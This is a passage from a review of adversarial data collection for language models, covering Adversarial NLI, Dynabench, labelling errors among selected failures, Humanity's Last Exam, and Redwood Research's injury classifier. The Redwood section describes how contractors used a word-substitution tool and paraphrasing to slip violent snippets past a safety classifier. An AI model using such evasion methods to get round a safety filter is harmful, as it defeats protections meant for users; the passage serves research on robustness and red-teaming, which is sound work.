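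Nie's own results fit the objection. After BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa had all trained on the same data, RoBERTa led BERT by 5 points on MNLI and by more than 16 on the round 1 test, which consisted of BERT's failures. On the round 2 and 3 tests, which consisted of RoBERTa's failures, it led BERT by less than a point. XLNet, which was slightly behind RoBERTa on MNLI, beat it by 1.8 points in round 2 and 3.9 in round 3. Phang and colleagues later also found that tests built this way tend to penalise the attacked model.

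Bowman and Dahl also worry that adversarial selection leaves out skills the attacked model already has. If that model handles negation well, few examples with negation will reach the test, and a later model could get worse at negation without anyone noticing. They agree with the proponents of adversarial testing that models had become too good for the existing tests while still making elementary mistakes, but they propose building ordinary tests that are harder, larger and more carefully labelled.

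In the same month, a group that included several of Nie's co-authors proposed making the attacks permanent. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, present a website where people try to fool current models, other people verify the failures, and researchers use them to train and test the next models. It opened with four tasks: NLI, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech, for which it used the data of Vidgen and colleagues. (Kiela and colleagues give a verified error rate of 33.24% for NLI. That is hard to reconcile with Nie's 9.5%, since the first three rounds supplied all but about 1,000 of the examples.)

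To address dependence on one model, they propose renewing the test. If a new model comes first only because its weaknesses are different, it can be the target of the next round, where writers will look for those weaknesses. They also recommend attacking several kinds of model at once, as the fourth NLI round on Dynabench did with two different designs. To catch regressions, they would test each model on all the earlier rounds and on good ordinary tests.

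A new round eventually corrects a misleading ranking, but the ranking can mislead people until then. Kiela and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee fairness to models that don't yet exist. New rounds are also expensive. Each Adversarial NLI example costs about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, and the price rises as models become harder to fool.

Changing the test makes it hard to compare this year's score with last year's. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by having developers upload the model itself, so that Dynabench could run old models on new tests. *Dynatask* (2022) then provided shared software for setting up new tasks on the site.

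Bowman and Dahl instead propose competitions in which people attack every one of several systems, and the organisers compare how difficult it is to find valid failures in each. Failed attempts count too. These competitions could run periodically, with ordinary tests for routine work in between.

Meta AI claimed that adding new rounds made Adversarial NLI "impossible to saturate", but that can only be true while someone keeps adding them. The three published rounds are as fixed as any other test. In a talk on the dataset, Nie and colleagues reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 on the three rounds when given a few examples in its input. Those scores are close to what guessing would score, but they are six years old and provide little evidence about current models. The next section covers an experiment that continued NLI attacks for 20 rounds.

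### Wrong labels among the failures

Keeping only the examples that a model gets wrong also collects examples with wrong labels. Suppose people write 10,000 examples for a task with two possible labels, and 2% of the labels are wrong. The model gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not the label is correct.

The model gets 490 of the 9,800 correctly labelled examples wrong, and these are real failures. It gives the true answer to 190 of the 200 wrongly labelled examples, but these also look like failures because the answers don't match the labels. The researchers therefore see 680 apparent failures, and 190 of them (about 28%) are labelling errors.

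If the model improves to 99%, it makes only 98 real mistakes on the correctly labelled examples. The wrong labels now produce 198 apparent failures, so they account for about 67% of the total. In general, with a share *e* of wrong labels and a model accuracy of *a*, the share of apparent failures that are labelling errors is

*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

Label verification reduces the problem, but a better model requires more checking. If checkers catch nine out of ten wrong labels and never reject a correct one, labelling errors fall to about 4% of the failures for the 95% model, but only to about 17% for the 99% model.

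Nie's writers had a higher error rate than the 2% in this example. In round 1 the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of the examples, but checkers confirmed failures on only 18.3%, so about 38% of the apparent failures were unconfirmed. That share rose to about half in rounds 2 and 3. The formula predicts such a rise when the model improves, although some of the rejected examples were probably ambiguous rather than plainly wrong. The procedure also favours bad labels, because a writer who misreads the passage will seem to beat the model on the first try. Nie and colleagues countered this by paying a bonus only for failures that other people confirmed.

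Some doubtful examples got through anyway. The linguist who examined 500 verified failures from each round marked 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable. In another example, the label depends on the current year, which the passage does not give. The passage described *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same name, and the statement was that the film "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". Two checkers agreed with the writer that this followed, and it was true in 2019. There is a good case for calling the statement a contradiction in 2026, but the test will mark a model wrong for doing so.

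Careful readers can also disagree about the right label. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American speakers would say no, but some regulatory officials have argued that it does. We learn little about a model from such an example, whichever label it has.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a much better-known test, later used the same kind of selection on questions that few people can check. It contains 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organisers, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, offered $500,000 in prizes.

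Contributors had to test each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed to answer it correctly. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve these questions, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. The organisers also kept a private set of questions to detect models that had overfitted to the public ones.

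When the test appeared, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these low scores partly to the filter. The models scored above zero because their answers vary from one run to the next.

A question with a wrong reference answer will nearly always pass such a filter, since it is removed only if a model gives the same wrong answer. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong reference answers, those 2,100 questions would make up about 16% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. The reviewers would have to find them in fields where few people can work out the answer. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree on 15.4% of the questions, and on about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health.

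Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked the whole test at the Chinese company Alibaba, using outside experts, repeated answers from several models and a final decision by their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. In some cases they repaired only the explanation, which does not affect scores. One faulty question was about a technique in which a small model proposes words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. Test-takers had to say how often the second model would accept a proposal if both were the same model. In theory the answer is "always", but the reference answer was "less than always", because a computer may use different routines for the two models' calculations and get slightly different numbers.

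They then ran models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer had changed.

| Model | Original test | Repaired test | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
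| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

These were leading models in early 2026, and they score many times higher on the original test than models did at its launch. The repairs raised their scores by another 8 to 12 points. The size of the gains suggests that the wording or answer had changed in roughly a quarter of the text-only questions.

All four models did better on the repaired questions than on the repaired test as a whole. Some of these questions may never have been especially hard, and may have passed the original filter only because their reference answers were wrong. But the repairs may also have inflated the models' scores. Zhai and colleagues used answers from leading models to find suspicious questions and suggest corrections, which could have drawn the new reference answers towards what models tend to say. Human experts made the final decisions, but the models' answers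 may still have influenced them.

Wrong reference answers can also make a model look overconfident. Phan and colleagues asked each model for its confidence and found that models often gave wrong answers confidently. Their measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy was above 70 for every model. For GPT-5.2, the same kind of measure fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions after the repairs. The model had apparently given many confident, correct answers that the original test marked as wrong.

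Faulty items also build up among the failures on an unfiltered test, because good models gradually solve the sound ones. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which automatic tests decide whether a model's code works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. Epoch AI (2026, *SWE-bench Verified*) and The Decoder report that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so even if the 362 problems outside the audit are sound, a perfect programmer could fail 16% of the set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

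## Two controlled experiments on whether adversarial data trains better models

Dinan and colleagues found that a classifier did best on the kind of message it had trained on, whether attacks or ordinary messages. Nie and colleagues raised RoBERTa's scores on their adversarial tests, but they also gave it over 160,000 more training examples. A developer who can pay for 10,000 new examples can't tell from either result whether people should write them against a model or freely.

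Whether adversarial examples make good training data is a separate question from whether they make good tests. Bowman and Dahl had argued against adversarial tests, but Bowman accepted in a talk abstract for *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022) that adversarial collection can be "quite useful" for gathering training data.

### Attacking weaker and stronger models

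In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) examined how the strength of the attacked model affects the training data. In their task, a person asks a question about a Wikipedia passage and the model answers with a run of words from the passage. They trained BiDAF (a 2017 design that predates BERT), BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD. Crowdworkers saw the model's answer to each question and kept asking questions until the model got one wrong. An answer counted as right if its F1 score, which measures its word overlap with the worker's own answer, was above 40%, so "New York City" would pass if the worker's answer was "New York".

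Bartolo and colleagues had workers write questions to beat three models. The workers beat BiDAF with 59.4% of their questions, BERT with 47.1% and RoBERTa with 44.0%. The researchers collected 10,000 training questions against each model and compared them with 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 after training on each set. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches. DROP is a test that people wrote against BiDAF, and many of its questions require comparing quantities.

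| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP | Questions that beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From SQuAD | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 | 41.0 |

Training on any of the three adversarial sets greatly improved scores on the questions that had beaten RoBERTa. Even the set written against the much weaker BiDAF added 18 points. The copy of RoBERTa that the workers attacked had scored only 5.9 on the RoBERTa questions, but a second copy, trained on the same data with a different random seed, scored 26.7, so many of the questions had exploited quirks of the first copy.

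RoBERTa's scores on questions that people wrote without a model depended on which model the workers had attacked to produce its training data. Training on attacks against BiDAF lowered its score by 2.8 points on SQuAD and raised it by 4.1 on Natural Questions. Attacks against stronger models gave lower scores on both. Bartolo and colleagues read 100 questions from each set to find out why. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the questions in SQuAD, 42% in Natural Questions and 8% in the attacks against BiDAF. As the attacked model got stronger, more questions required outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning, so they looked less like the questions people normally ask.

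Adding the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set of 87,599 questions eliminated the drop in SQuAD score. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD without the additions and 86.5 to 86.7 with them. Its score on the questions it had previously answered incorrectly still rose, from 26.7 to between 42.4 and 45.9.

A weak model may be unable to learn from adversarial data. After training on the 10,000 questions it had answered incorrectly, BiDAF scored 11.6 on similar questions. Its SQuAD score was 20.9, compared with 54.3 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions.

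This comparison was not fully controlled, because the sets differed in more than the presence of a model. Other crowdworkers had written the SQuAD questions in an earlier project. A model trained on SQuAD also has an unfair advantage on a SQuAD test, because the same people wrote the training and test questions under the same instructions.

### Assigning writers at random

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) dealt with both problems in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They recruited 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions, and randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool the slightly more accurate ELECTRA, and the third wrote without a model.

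Every group of writers received the same 10,000 passages from the openings of Wikipedia articles, and almost the same instructions. Writers earned $0.75 for five questions about a passage, and those working against a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced about 50,000 questions per group.

Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of equal size. If, for example, two of a writer's five questions about a passage fooled BERT, those two went into a set of fooling questions. Two drawn at random from the same five, whether or not they had fooled BERT, went into a set of attempts, and two drawn at random from the freely written questions about that passage went into an ordinary set. Repeating this for every passage on which someone had fooled BERT gave about 11,300 questions per set. They trained BERT,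 RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set and averaged the results over ten runs.

They first tested the models on the adversarial questions from Bartolo and colleagues, measuring exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BERT, rather than on ordinary questions, raised its score by 9.1 points on questions written to fool RoBERTa, 9.3 on those written to fool BERT and 6.2 on those written to fool BiDAF. (These gains are from the paper's text. The scores in its table imply a gain of 10.2 points on the questions written to fool BERT.) RoBERTa still got most of the questions in each set wrong, scoring 21.9, 30.2 and 46.3 respectively.

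They also used 12 outside tests, which included questions on biomedical papers, news stories, school textbooks and film plots. The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores, with a simple average in the last row.

| Test | Ordinary questions | Attempts to fool BERT | Questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 41.3 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| DuoRC | 41.1 | 36.7 | 31.4 |
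| RelationExtraction | 72.6 | 71.0 | 67.0 |
| RACE | 29.5 | 31.6 | 28.2 |
| TextbookQA | 35.6 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
| HotpotQA | 52.0 | 50.7 | 46.5 |
| Natural Questions | 47.9 | 48.1 | 41.6 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| SearchQA | 24.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| Average | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |

Training on the fooling questions gave lower scores than training on ordinary questions on 11 of the 12 tests, often by 5 to 10 points. The exception was DROP, whose questions people had also written to fool a model. The questions that fooled ELECTRA did less harm. RoBERTa scored lower when trained on them than on ordinary questions on 10 of the 12 tests, by about 2 points on average.

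Adding the fooling questions to ordinary training data still hurt RoBERTa's results. The model averaged 46.6 on the 12 tests after training on 23,100 questions from Natural Questions alone. Adding the 11,300 ordinary questions raised the average to 47.7, while adding the 11,300 fooling questions lowered it to 42.2.

The two studies' results are compatible, because mixing protected the model on familiar questions and the damage appeared on questions from other sources. Bartolo and colleagues, who found that mixing prevents the loss, measured it on SQuAD, which had also supplied most of the training data. Kaushik and colleagues found much the same when they tested on the kind of question that made up most of their own training data. On those questions, RoBERTa scored 73.5 without the fooling questions in its training data and 72.6 with them.

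### Keeping the failed attacks

The set of attempts helps explain the loss. Unlike the ordinary set, it was written by people trying to fool BERT, and it includes the questions BERT answered correctly, which the fooling set leaves out. Asking people to attack BERT lowered RoBERTa's average on the outside tests by 1.3 points, and discarding the failed attacks lowered it by another 4.6 points.

Discarding the failed attacks had little benefit. RoBERTa scored 21.3, 31.3 and 48.0 on the three adversarial tests when trained on the attempts, about the same as when trained on the fooling questions. A developer who pays people to attack a model should therefore probably train on the failed attacks too.

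One reason may be that the fooling questions included fewer of some common kinds of question. Writers earned more by avoiding what BERT did well, such as finding dates. Among about 1,130 questions held back from each set, 148 ordinary questions, 103 attempts and 50 fooling questions began with "when". Questions beginning with "who" also became rarer. But in samples of 100 from each set, 7 ordinary questions, 18 attempts and 11 fooling questions required numerical reasoning. That fits the scores on DROP, where calculation matters and models trained on the attempts did best.

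Wrong reference answers may be another reason. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded a writer's work if at least 20% of the checked questions were faulty. Selecting a model's failures also selects labelling errors, as the previous section showed. About 13,600 of the roughly 50,000 attempts to fool BERT succeeded. If 5% of all attempts had wrong reference answers, and nearly all of those counted as successes, they would make up about 18% of the successes.

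Some of the questions were also odd. One that fooled BERT, "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", asks for two things, but the model can answer with only one run of words. Nie and colleagues, by contrast, found their verified failures more useful for training than unchecked examples. But they worked on a different task, so this does not prove that wrong answers caused the difference in results.

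Kaushik and colleagues suggest keeping the mix of questions closer to normal by having writers edit existing questions until the model fails.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik's writers attacked models that stayed the same throughout. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when developers retrain the model many times. Doing this with thousands of passages would have been too expensive, so the researchers used ten. The passages came from old books and covered subjects such as the telephone, yellow fever, Michael Faraday's childhood and the death of Socrates. The task was again natural language inference, but with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into one label.

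They collected statements in three ways at once, with different workers for each:

- One group wrote without a model.
- Another attacked a fixed copy of RoBERTa (static collection).
- The third attacked a copy that the researchers retrained after each round on everything the group had written so far (dynamic collection).

Each group wrote 550 statements per round for 20 rounds, and a round took about a day. At least three other workers labelled each statement. The researchers kept it if all three agreed, or if four out of five agreed after two more labelled it. The three resulting sets contained 7,684 ordinary statements, 7,102 statements from static collection and 6,911 from dynamic collection.

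For the final test, three of the researchers wrote 680 statements about the same ten passages and five other specialists wrote 320, all without using a model. Fifteen crowdworkers labelled each statement, and the researchers removed 21 for which too few workers chose the intended label. People scored 93.2% on the rest.

After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was the most accurate. Accuracy soon levelled off with ordinary data but kept rising with adversarial data. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The best model trained on dynamic data reached 84.4% accuracy, which implies about 79% for ordinary data. Static collection produced results between the two, and all the differences were statistically significant.

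An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because workers took longer to write and check it. A fair comparison on equal budgets would therefore give the ordinary method about twice as many examples. Wallace and colleagues still judge adversarial collection better value in the long run, because adding more ordinary examples was barely raising accuracy by the end.

Some of the advantage was specific to RoBERTa. When the researchers trained ALBERT, a different model, on the three finished sets, it scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with static data and 85.8% with dynamic data. The ranking was the same, but dynamic data reduced errors by only about 16% compared with ordinary data.

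### How the statements differed

Wallace and colleagues compared equal-sized samples of 6,911 statements from each method.

| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Words per statement | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
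| Accuracy of a model that sees only the statement | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

In the last round, someone writing without a model stated that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, which the passage says almost directly. Someone else fooled the retrained model by writing that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts, which a reader has to infer from his father being one of ten children. The sentences in the dynamic set also grew more complex from round to round, unlike those in the other two sets.

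The word counts are weak evidence of variety because longer statements contain more distinct words. The dynamic statements were about 20% longer than the ordinary ones but used only about 8% more distinct words. The similarity scores are better evidence because they compare each statement with the one most like it, and the dynamic statements were the least alike.

By the same measure, statements written against the fixed model were slightly more alike than those written without a model. A writer who finds a trick that fools a fixed model can reuse it in every round, and the fooling rate against that model stayed roughly constant. Against the retrained model, the rate fell as old tricks stopped working. How often developers retrain therefore affects what people write, which also mattered in the Redwood Research project described in the next section.

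Labels were harder to predict from the statement alone in both adversarial sets than in the ordinary set. A model given only the statements, without the passages, still labeled nearly 70% of the adversarial ones correctly. That is well above chance, since the task has two fairly balanced labels.

### Whether the two experiments conflict

Wallace and colleagues expected many rounds to overcome the weakness that Kaushik and colleagues had found after one. Wallace's results suggest that the number of rounds isn't the main explanation. Like Kaushik's writers, one of Wallace's groups attacked a model that was never retrained. The group produced fewer examples than the 11,300 in Kaushik's sets, but its data still trained better models than ordinary data did.

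The passages are the more likely explanation. Kaushik's training sets had about three questions per passage, and the outside tests used other texts, whereas Wallace's had about 700 statements per passage, and the test reused the same ten passages. After several hundred statements about one paragraph, people writing freely have probably used up the obvious ones and begun to repeat themselves, while people trying to fool a model have a reason to look for something new. With only three questions per passage, there is much less repetition to avoid.

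Wallace and colleagues also tested their final models on other texts, using MNLI and HANS. In HANS, the statement shares many words with the text but often doesn't follow from it. The models trained on ordinary, static and dynamic data scored about the same as each other and as the model they had started from. Neither experiment showed that adversarial data improved a model on ordinary examples about unfamiliar texts.

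Kaushik and colleagues found a drop in performance on unfamiliar texts, while Wallace and colleagues did not. The starting models may explain the difference. Wallace's RoBERTa had already trained on about a million NLI examples, so 7,000 more about only ten passages could do little to change its performance on other texts. In Kaushik's experiment, the adversarial questions made up either all of the question-answering data or about a third of it. More thorough label verification may also have helped Wallace and colleagues avoid a drop.

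Their test may favour adversarial data as well. The researchers meant it to be challenging and to cover many kinds of reasoning, though nobody wrote it against a model. Three of the researchers wrote more than two thirds of it. Such statements may resemble attacks more than what people would write casually. A second test gave the same ranking, but it combined examples held back from the three collections, two of which were adversarial. The 26% reduction in errors is good evidence about difficult statements on familiar passages, but weaker evidence about easy ones.

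The results favour dynamic collection for a team that can collect thousands of examples and whose model will answer questions about the same few documents for years, such as a company's manuals. If the team can collect only a few hundred examples per document, or if the model must handle new subjects, people should write most of the training data freely. Adversarial examples may still be worth adding if users are likely to attack the model, but the team should then test it on ordinary inputs from several outside sources. A test drawn from the team's usual training data could fail to detect the damage, as it would have in Kaushik's experiment.

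Neither experiment combined many rounds of retraining with thousands of passages and a test on unfamiliar ones. Wallace and colleagues argue that their method could produce more robust models if developers extended it to many more passages, and call for experiments on other tasks.

### Later and larger models

BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA each had fewer than 400 million parameters, and the researchers trained them for one task at a time. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated either experiment with a large current model.

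*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes four rounds of dynamic collection that produced 10,996 German examples for detecting hate speech. The researchers suggested candidate examples for annotators to check or use as inspiration, which made the annotators faster and their examples more effective. Training on the new data raised scores by 18 to 20 percentage points on the project's own test and on HateCheck. The dataset was also difficult for leading language models of the time. But the gain doesn't show whether 10,996 freely written examples would have helped less.

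With a much stronger model in the loop, the data might become less useful for ordinary tasks. In *Beat the AI*, training on questions written against stronger models helped less with ordinary questions. People also found those questions harder to answer, and checkers could confirm the answers to only 83% of the questions written against RoBERTa, compared with 88% for BiDAF. But a stronger model may learn more from difficult examples, as BERT and RoBERTa did from questions that barely improved BiDAF. Results from such small models don't establish which effect would be larger in a current model.

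## Redwood Research's injury filter: aiming for almost no failures, 2022

Kaushik, Wallace and their colleagues measured whether adversarial data raises a model's accuracy. An accurate model can still make rare mistakes, and for some uses even one is too many. In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tried to remove almost all such mistakes from a classifier by having people attack it and retraining it on what they found. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the project.

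### A filter for violent stories

The system is meant to continue stories without anyone getting hurt. A generator, a language model fine-tuned on fan fiction, reads three sentences and writes a fourth. A classifier then scores how likely the new sentence is to introduce an injury. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and the generator tries again, up to 100 times. The researchers attacked and retrained only the classifier.

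An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. A sentence also failed if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, the labelling guide ran to eight pages, and awkward cases from fan fiction included hurting a vampire, which counted, and hurting a zombie, which didn't.

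Ziegler and colleagues used injuries to stand in for the catastrophes that a future AI system might cause. They chose injuries because people without special training can usually recognise one, and because small models do reasonably well at the task. They also wanted a task where no program can reliably check the answer. Ziegler told the podcaster Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that researchers will eventually have to deal with goals that nobody can specify formally.

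Ziegler and colleagues wanted to avoid even a single failure in use, and were willing to accept many false alarms. Good average accuracy would fall far short of that goal. About 2.4% of the generator's sentences introduce an injury, so a classifier that catches 99% of injuries would still miss about 24,000 in 100 million sentences. The researchers assumed that people could check tens of thousands of sentences during training, but not hundreds of millions afterwards.

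### Three rounds of attacks

The baseline classifier was DeBERTa, a language model with 304 million parameters, fine-tuned on 166,210 snippets. Each snippet had three sentences of a story followed by a continuation. Contractors labelled about 10% of the snippets injurious, a higher share than usual because the researchers had chosen violent stories.

In the first round, contractors wrote stories by hand on a website that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit a story if they believed it contained an injury and the classifier scored it below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.

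In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased the hand-written stories. The researchers discarded every paraphrase the classifier already flagged, and contractors labelled the rest. Checking a story takes much less time than writing one, so this round produced 12,514 examples.

For the third round, the researchers built a tool that helped contractors rewrite injurious snippets. It highlighted the words that most influenced the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that lowered the score most. One demonstration started with a snippet in which a character expects to search through a hundred bodies in a building. After 23 minutes of swapping words and editing by hand, the snippet described the bodies as "mummified" and "rotting", yet its score had fallen from 67% to 0.2%. This round added 4,904 examples.

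As in Adversarial NLI, many apparent failures were not real ones, because the examples contained no injury. Labellers found an injury in 46% of the hand-written stories, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the rewrites. The labellers' verdicts went into the training data, so the snippets without injuries served as harmless examples.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried and failed to train a language model to write the attacks. They had no automatic way to tell whether it had found a real failure. If a program could reliably recognise the injuries that the classifier missed, they could have used that program as the classifier.

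To measure what each round contributed, Redwood trained three more classifiers, adding one round's examples each time. It removed the same number of ordinary snippets, so every classifier trained on 166,210 snippets and none benefited from extra data.

### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold blocks more injuries but also more harmless sentences, which can make the stories worse. To measure this effect, Ziegler and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of filtered and unfiltered continuations and choose the better one. A tie counted as half a win. If filtering did not reduce quality, filtered continuations would win 50% of comparisons. For each classifier, the researchers used the lowest threshold at which they could be fairly confident that the win rate was above 48%.

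With the resulting thresholds, the system rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. The classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. In use, they rejected 50 to 60% of everything the generator proposed, because violent scenes needed many tries. Filtered continuations still won 49.2% to 49.6% of comparisons with unfiltered ones, because the generator could nearly always write an acceptable replacement.

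This wasn't possible for a few prompts. One classifier rejected all 100 continuations of a passage about brewing a potion from powdered horn and daisy roots. In a demonstration by Astral Codex Ten, which used a looser threshold and a prompt about a plane dropping a nuclear bomb, the only continuation to pass was an author's note about writing fan fiction for the first time.

Much of the system's reliability came from the strict threshold. Without a filter, 2.4% of sentences introduced an injury. With the baseline classifier, which was trained without any attacks, the estimate at that threshold was 0.003%. Such a strict threshold may not suit other tasks. Ziegler told Filan that a story can go in many directions, and that he would expect a greater loss of quality where only a few answers are good.

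### How long it takes to find a failure

One of the project's two main measures was the time people needed to find a new failure. For attacks with the rewriting tool, the researchers gave each contractor a randomly chosen, unidentified classifier each day for 14 days. Other contractors checked that each successful attack contained an injury. The researchers then divided the total working time by the number of confirmed failures. A smaller experiment measured attacks with and without the tool.

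| Minutes per failure (95% interval) | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Contractors made new attacks on each classifier, so the times they took to fool the classifiers can be compared, unlike scores on a test built from one classifier's failures. Time also reflects effort better than a fooling rate does, because one carefully prepared attack may take longer than ten quick ones.

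Adversarial training therefore made the classifier about twice as hard to fool, a modest gain for a project that aimed for almost no failures. Over eight hours, one contractor using the tool would find about 37 failures in the baseline classifier and about 18 in the final one.

The researchers also tested each classifier on the attacks aimed at the others. The final classifier caught most attacks aimed at the earlier ones, while attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This suggests that retraining removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones, at least for this kind of attack.

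The final classifier's failures also seemed milder than the baseline's. A researcher rated the severity of ten attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. In the worst attack on the baseline, a character who has lost a hand is told that it was his only hand. In the worst attack on the final classifier, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies only that he has died. But these ratings were one person's opinion of 40 snippets, and the time measure does not account for severity.

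### Two or three misses in 2,447

The other main measure was how many injuries the classifiers missed in ordinary text. The researchers collected 100,033 new snippets without selecting for violence, and labellers found injuries in 2,447 of them. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many of every 100,000 sentences from the whole system would contain an injury.

| Classifier | Injuries missed | Harmless text rejected | Failures per 100,000 (95% interval) |
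|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0–7.0) |
| Plus hand-written attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0–10.0) |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0–8.0) |
| Plus rewrites | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0–5.6) |

The last column needs a correction for repeated tries. If the classifier accepts only 5% of the continuations of a violent scene, the generator needs 20 tries on average to get one accepted, and the classifier could miss an injury on each try. Ziegler and colleagues therefore estimated the acceptance rate for each prompt from 100 continuations and gave more weight to prompts with low rates.

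Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.30%. If the true rate were 0.30%, the researchers would see two or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.01%, they would see two or more only 2.5% of the time. For three misses, the interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.36%. The classifiers could therefore differ tenfold in reliability without this test showing it. Even if there had been no misses, a true rate of 0.1% would have been plausible.

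Ranking the classifiers would require a very large test set. Suppose one classifier misses 0.08% of injuries, another misses half as many, and their mistakes are unrelated. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 58,000 injurious sentences. At the natural rate of 2.4%, they would have to label about 2.4 million snippets to find that many.

The labels added more uncertainty. Two people labelled each test snippet, and they disagreed on 391 of them, far more than the number of injuries any classifier missed. A third person settled those cases. The labellers also had no "unsure" option, by mistake, so they had to call every borderline case injurious or harmless.

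Four snippets account for all the misses, and the researchers considered only one of them clearly injurious. That snippet, which mentions that a character called Alex has died, was missed by the first three classifiers and caught by the final one. The final classifier missed a remark that Logan "didn't look so good" the last time someone saw him, which the other three had flagged. Logan might have been hurt, ill or drunk. Retraining therefore fixed one mistake and introduced another, leaving the final classifier with the same total as the baseline. With so few cases, the result depends on what the researchers count as an injury.

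The test was also narrow for its size. The generator had trained on the first part of an alphabetical archive, where stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider were heavily overrepresented. Ziegler agreed with Filan that the test may therefore have measured mainly one kind of injury.

### What the researchers found afterwards

In September 2022, Ziegler reassessed the work under his username, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*. He wrote that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that its original announcement had been too positive. He separated the results of some quick follow-up checks from what he called "informed speculation" about their causes.

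His first conclusion is that adversarial training did not reduce the rate of random failures. The 2,447 injuries alone can't establish this, since a large improvement or decline could have gone undetected. Looser thresholds provide better evidence, because every classifier misses more injuries and differences are easier to see. At those thresholds, too, Ziegler and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between the classifiers on ordinary text.

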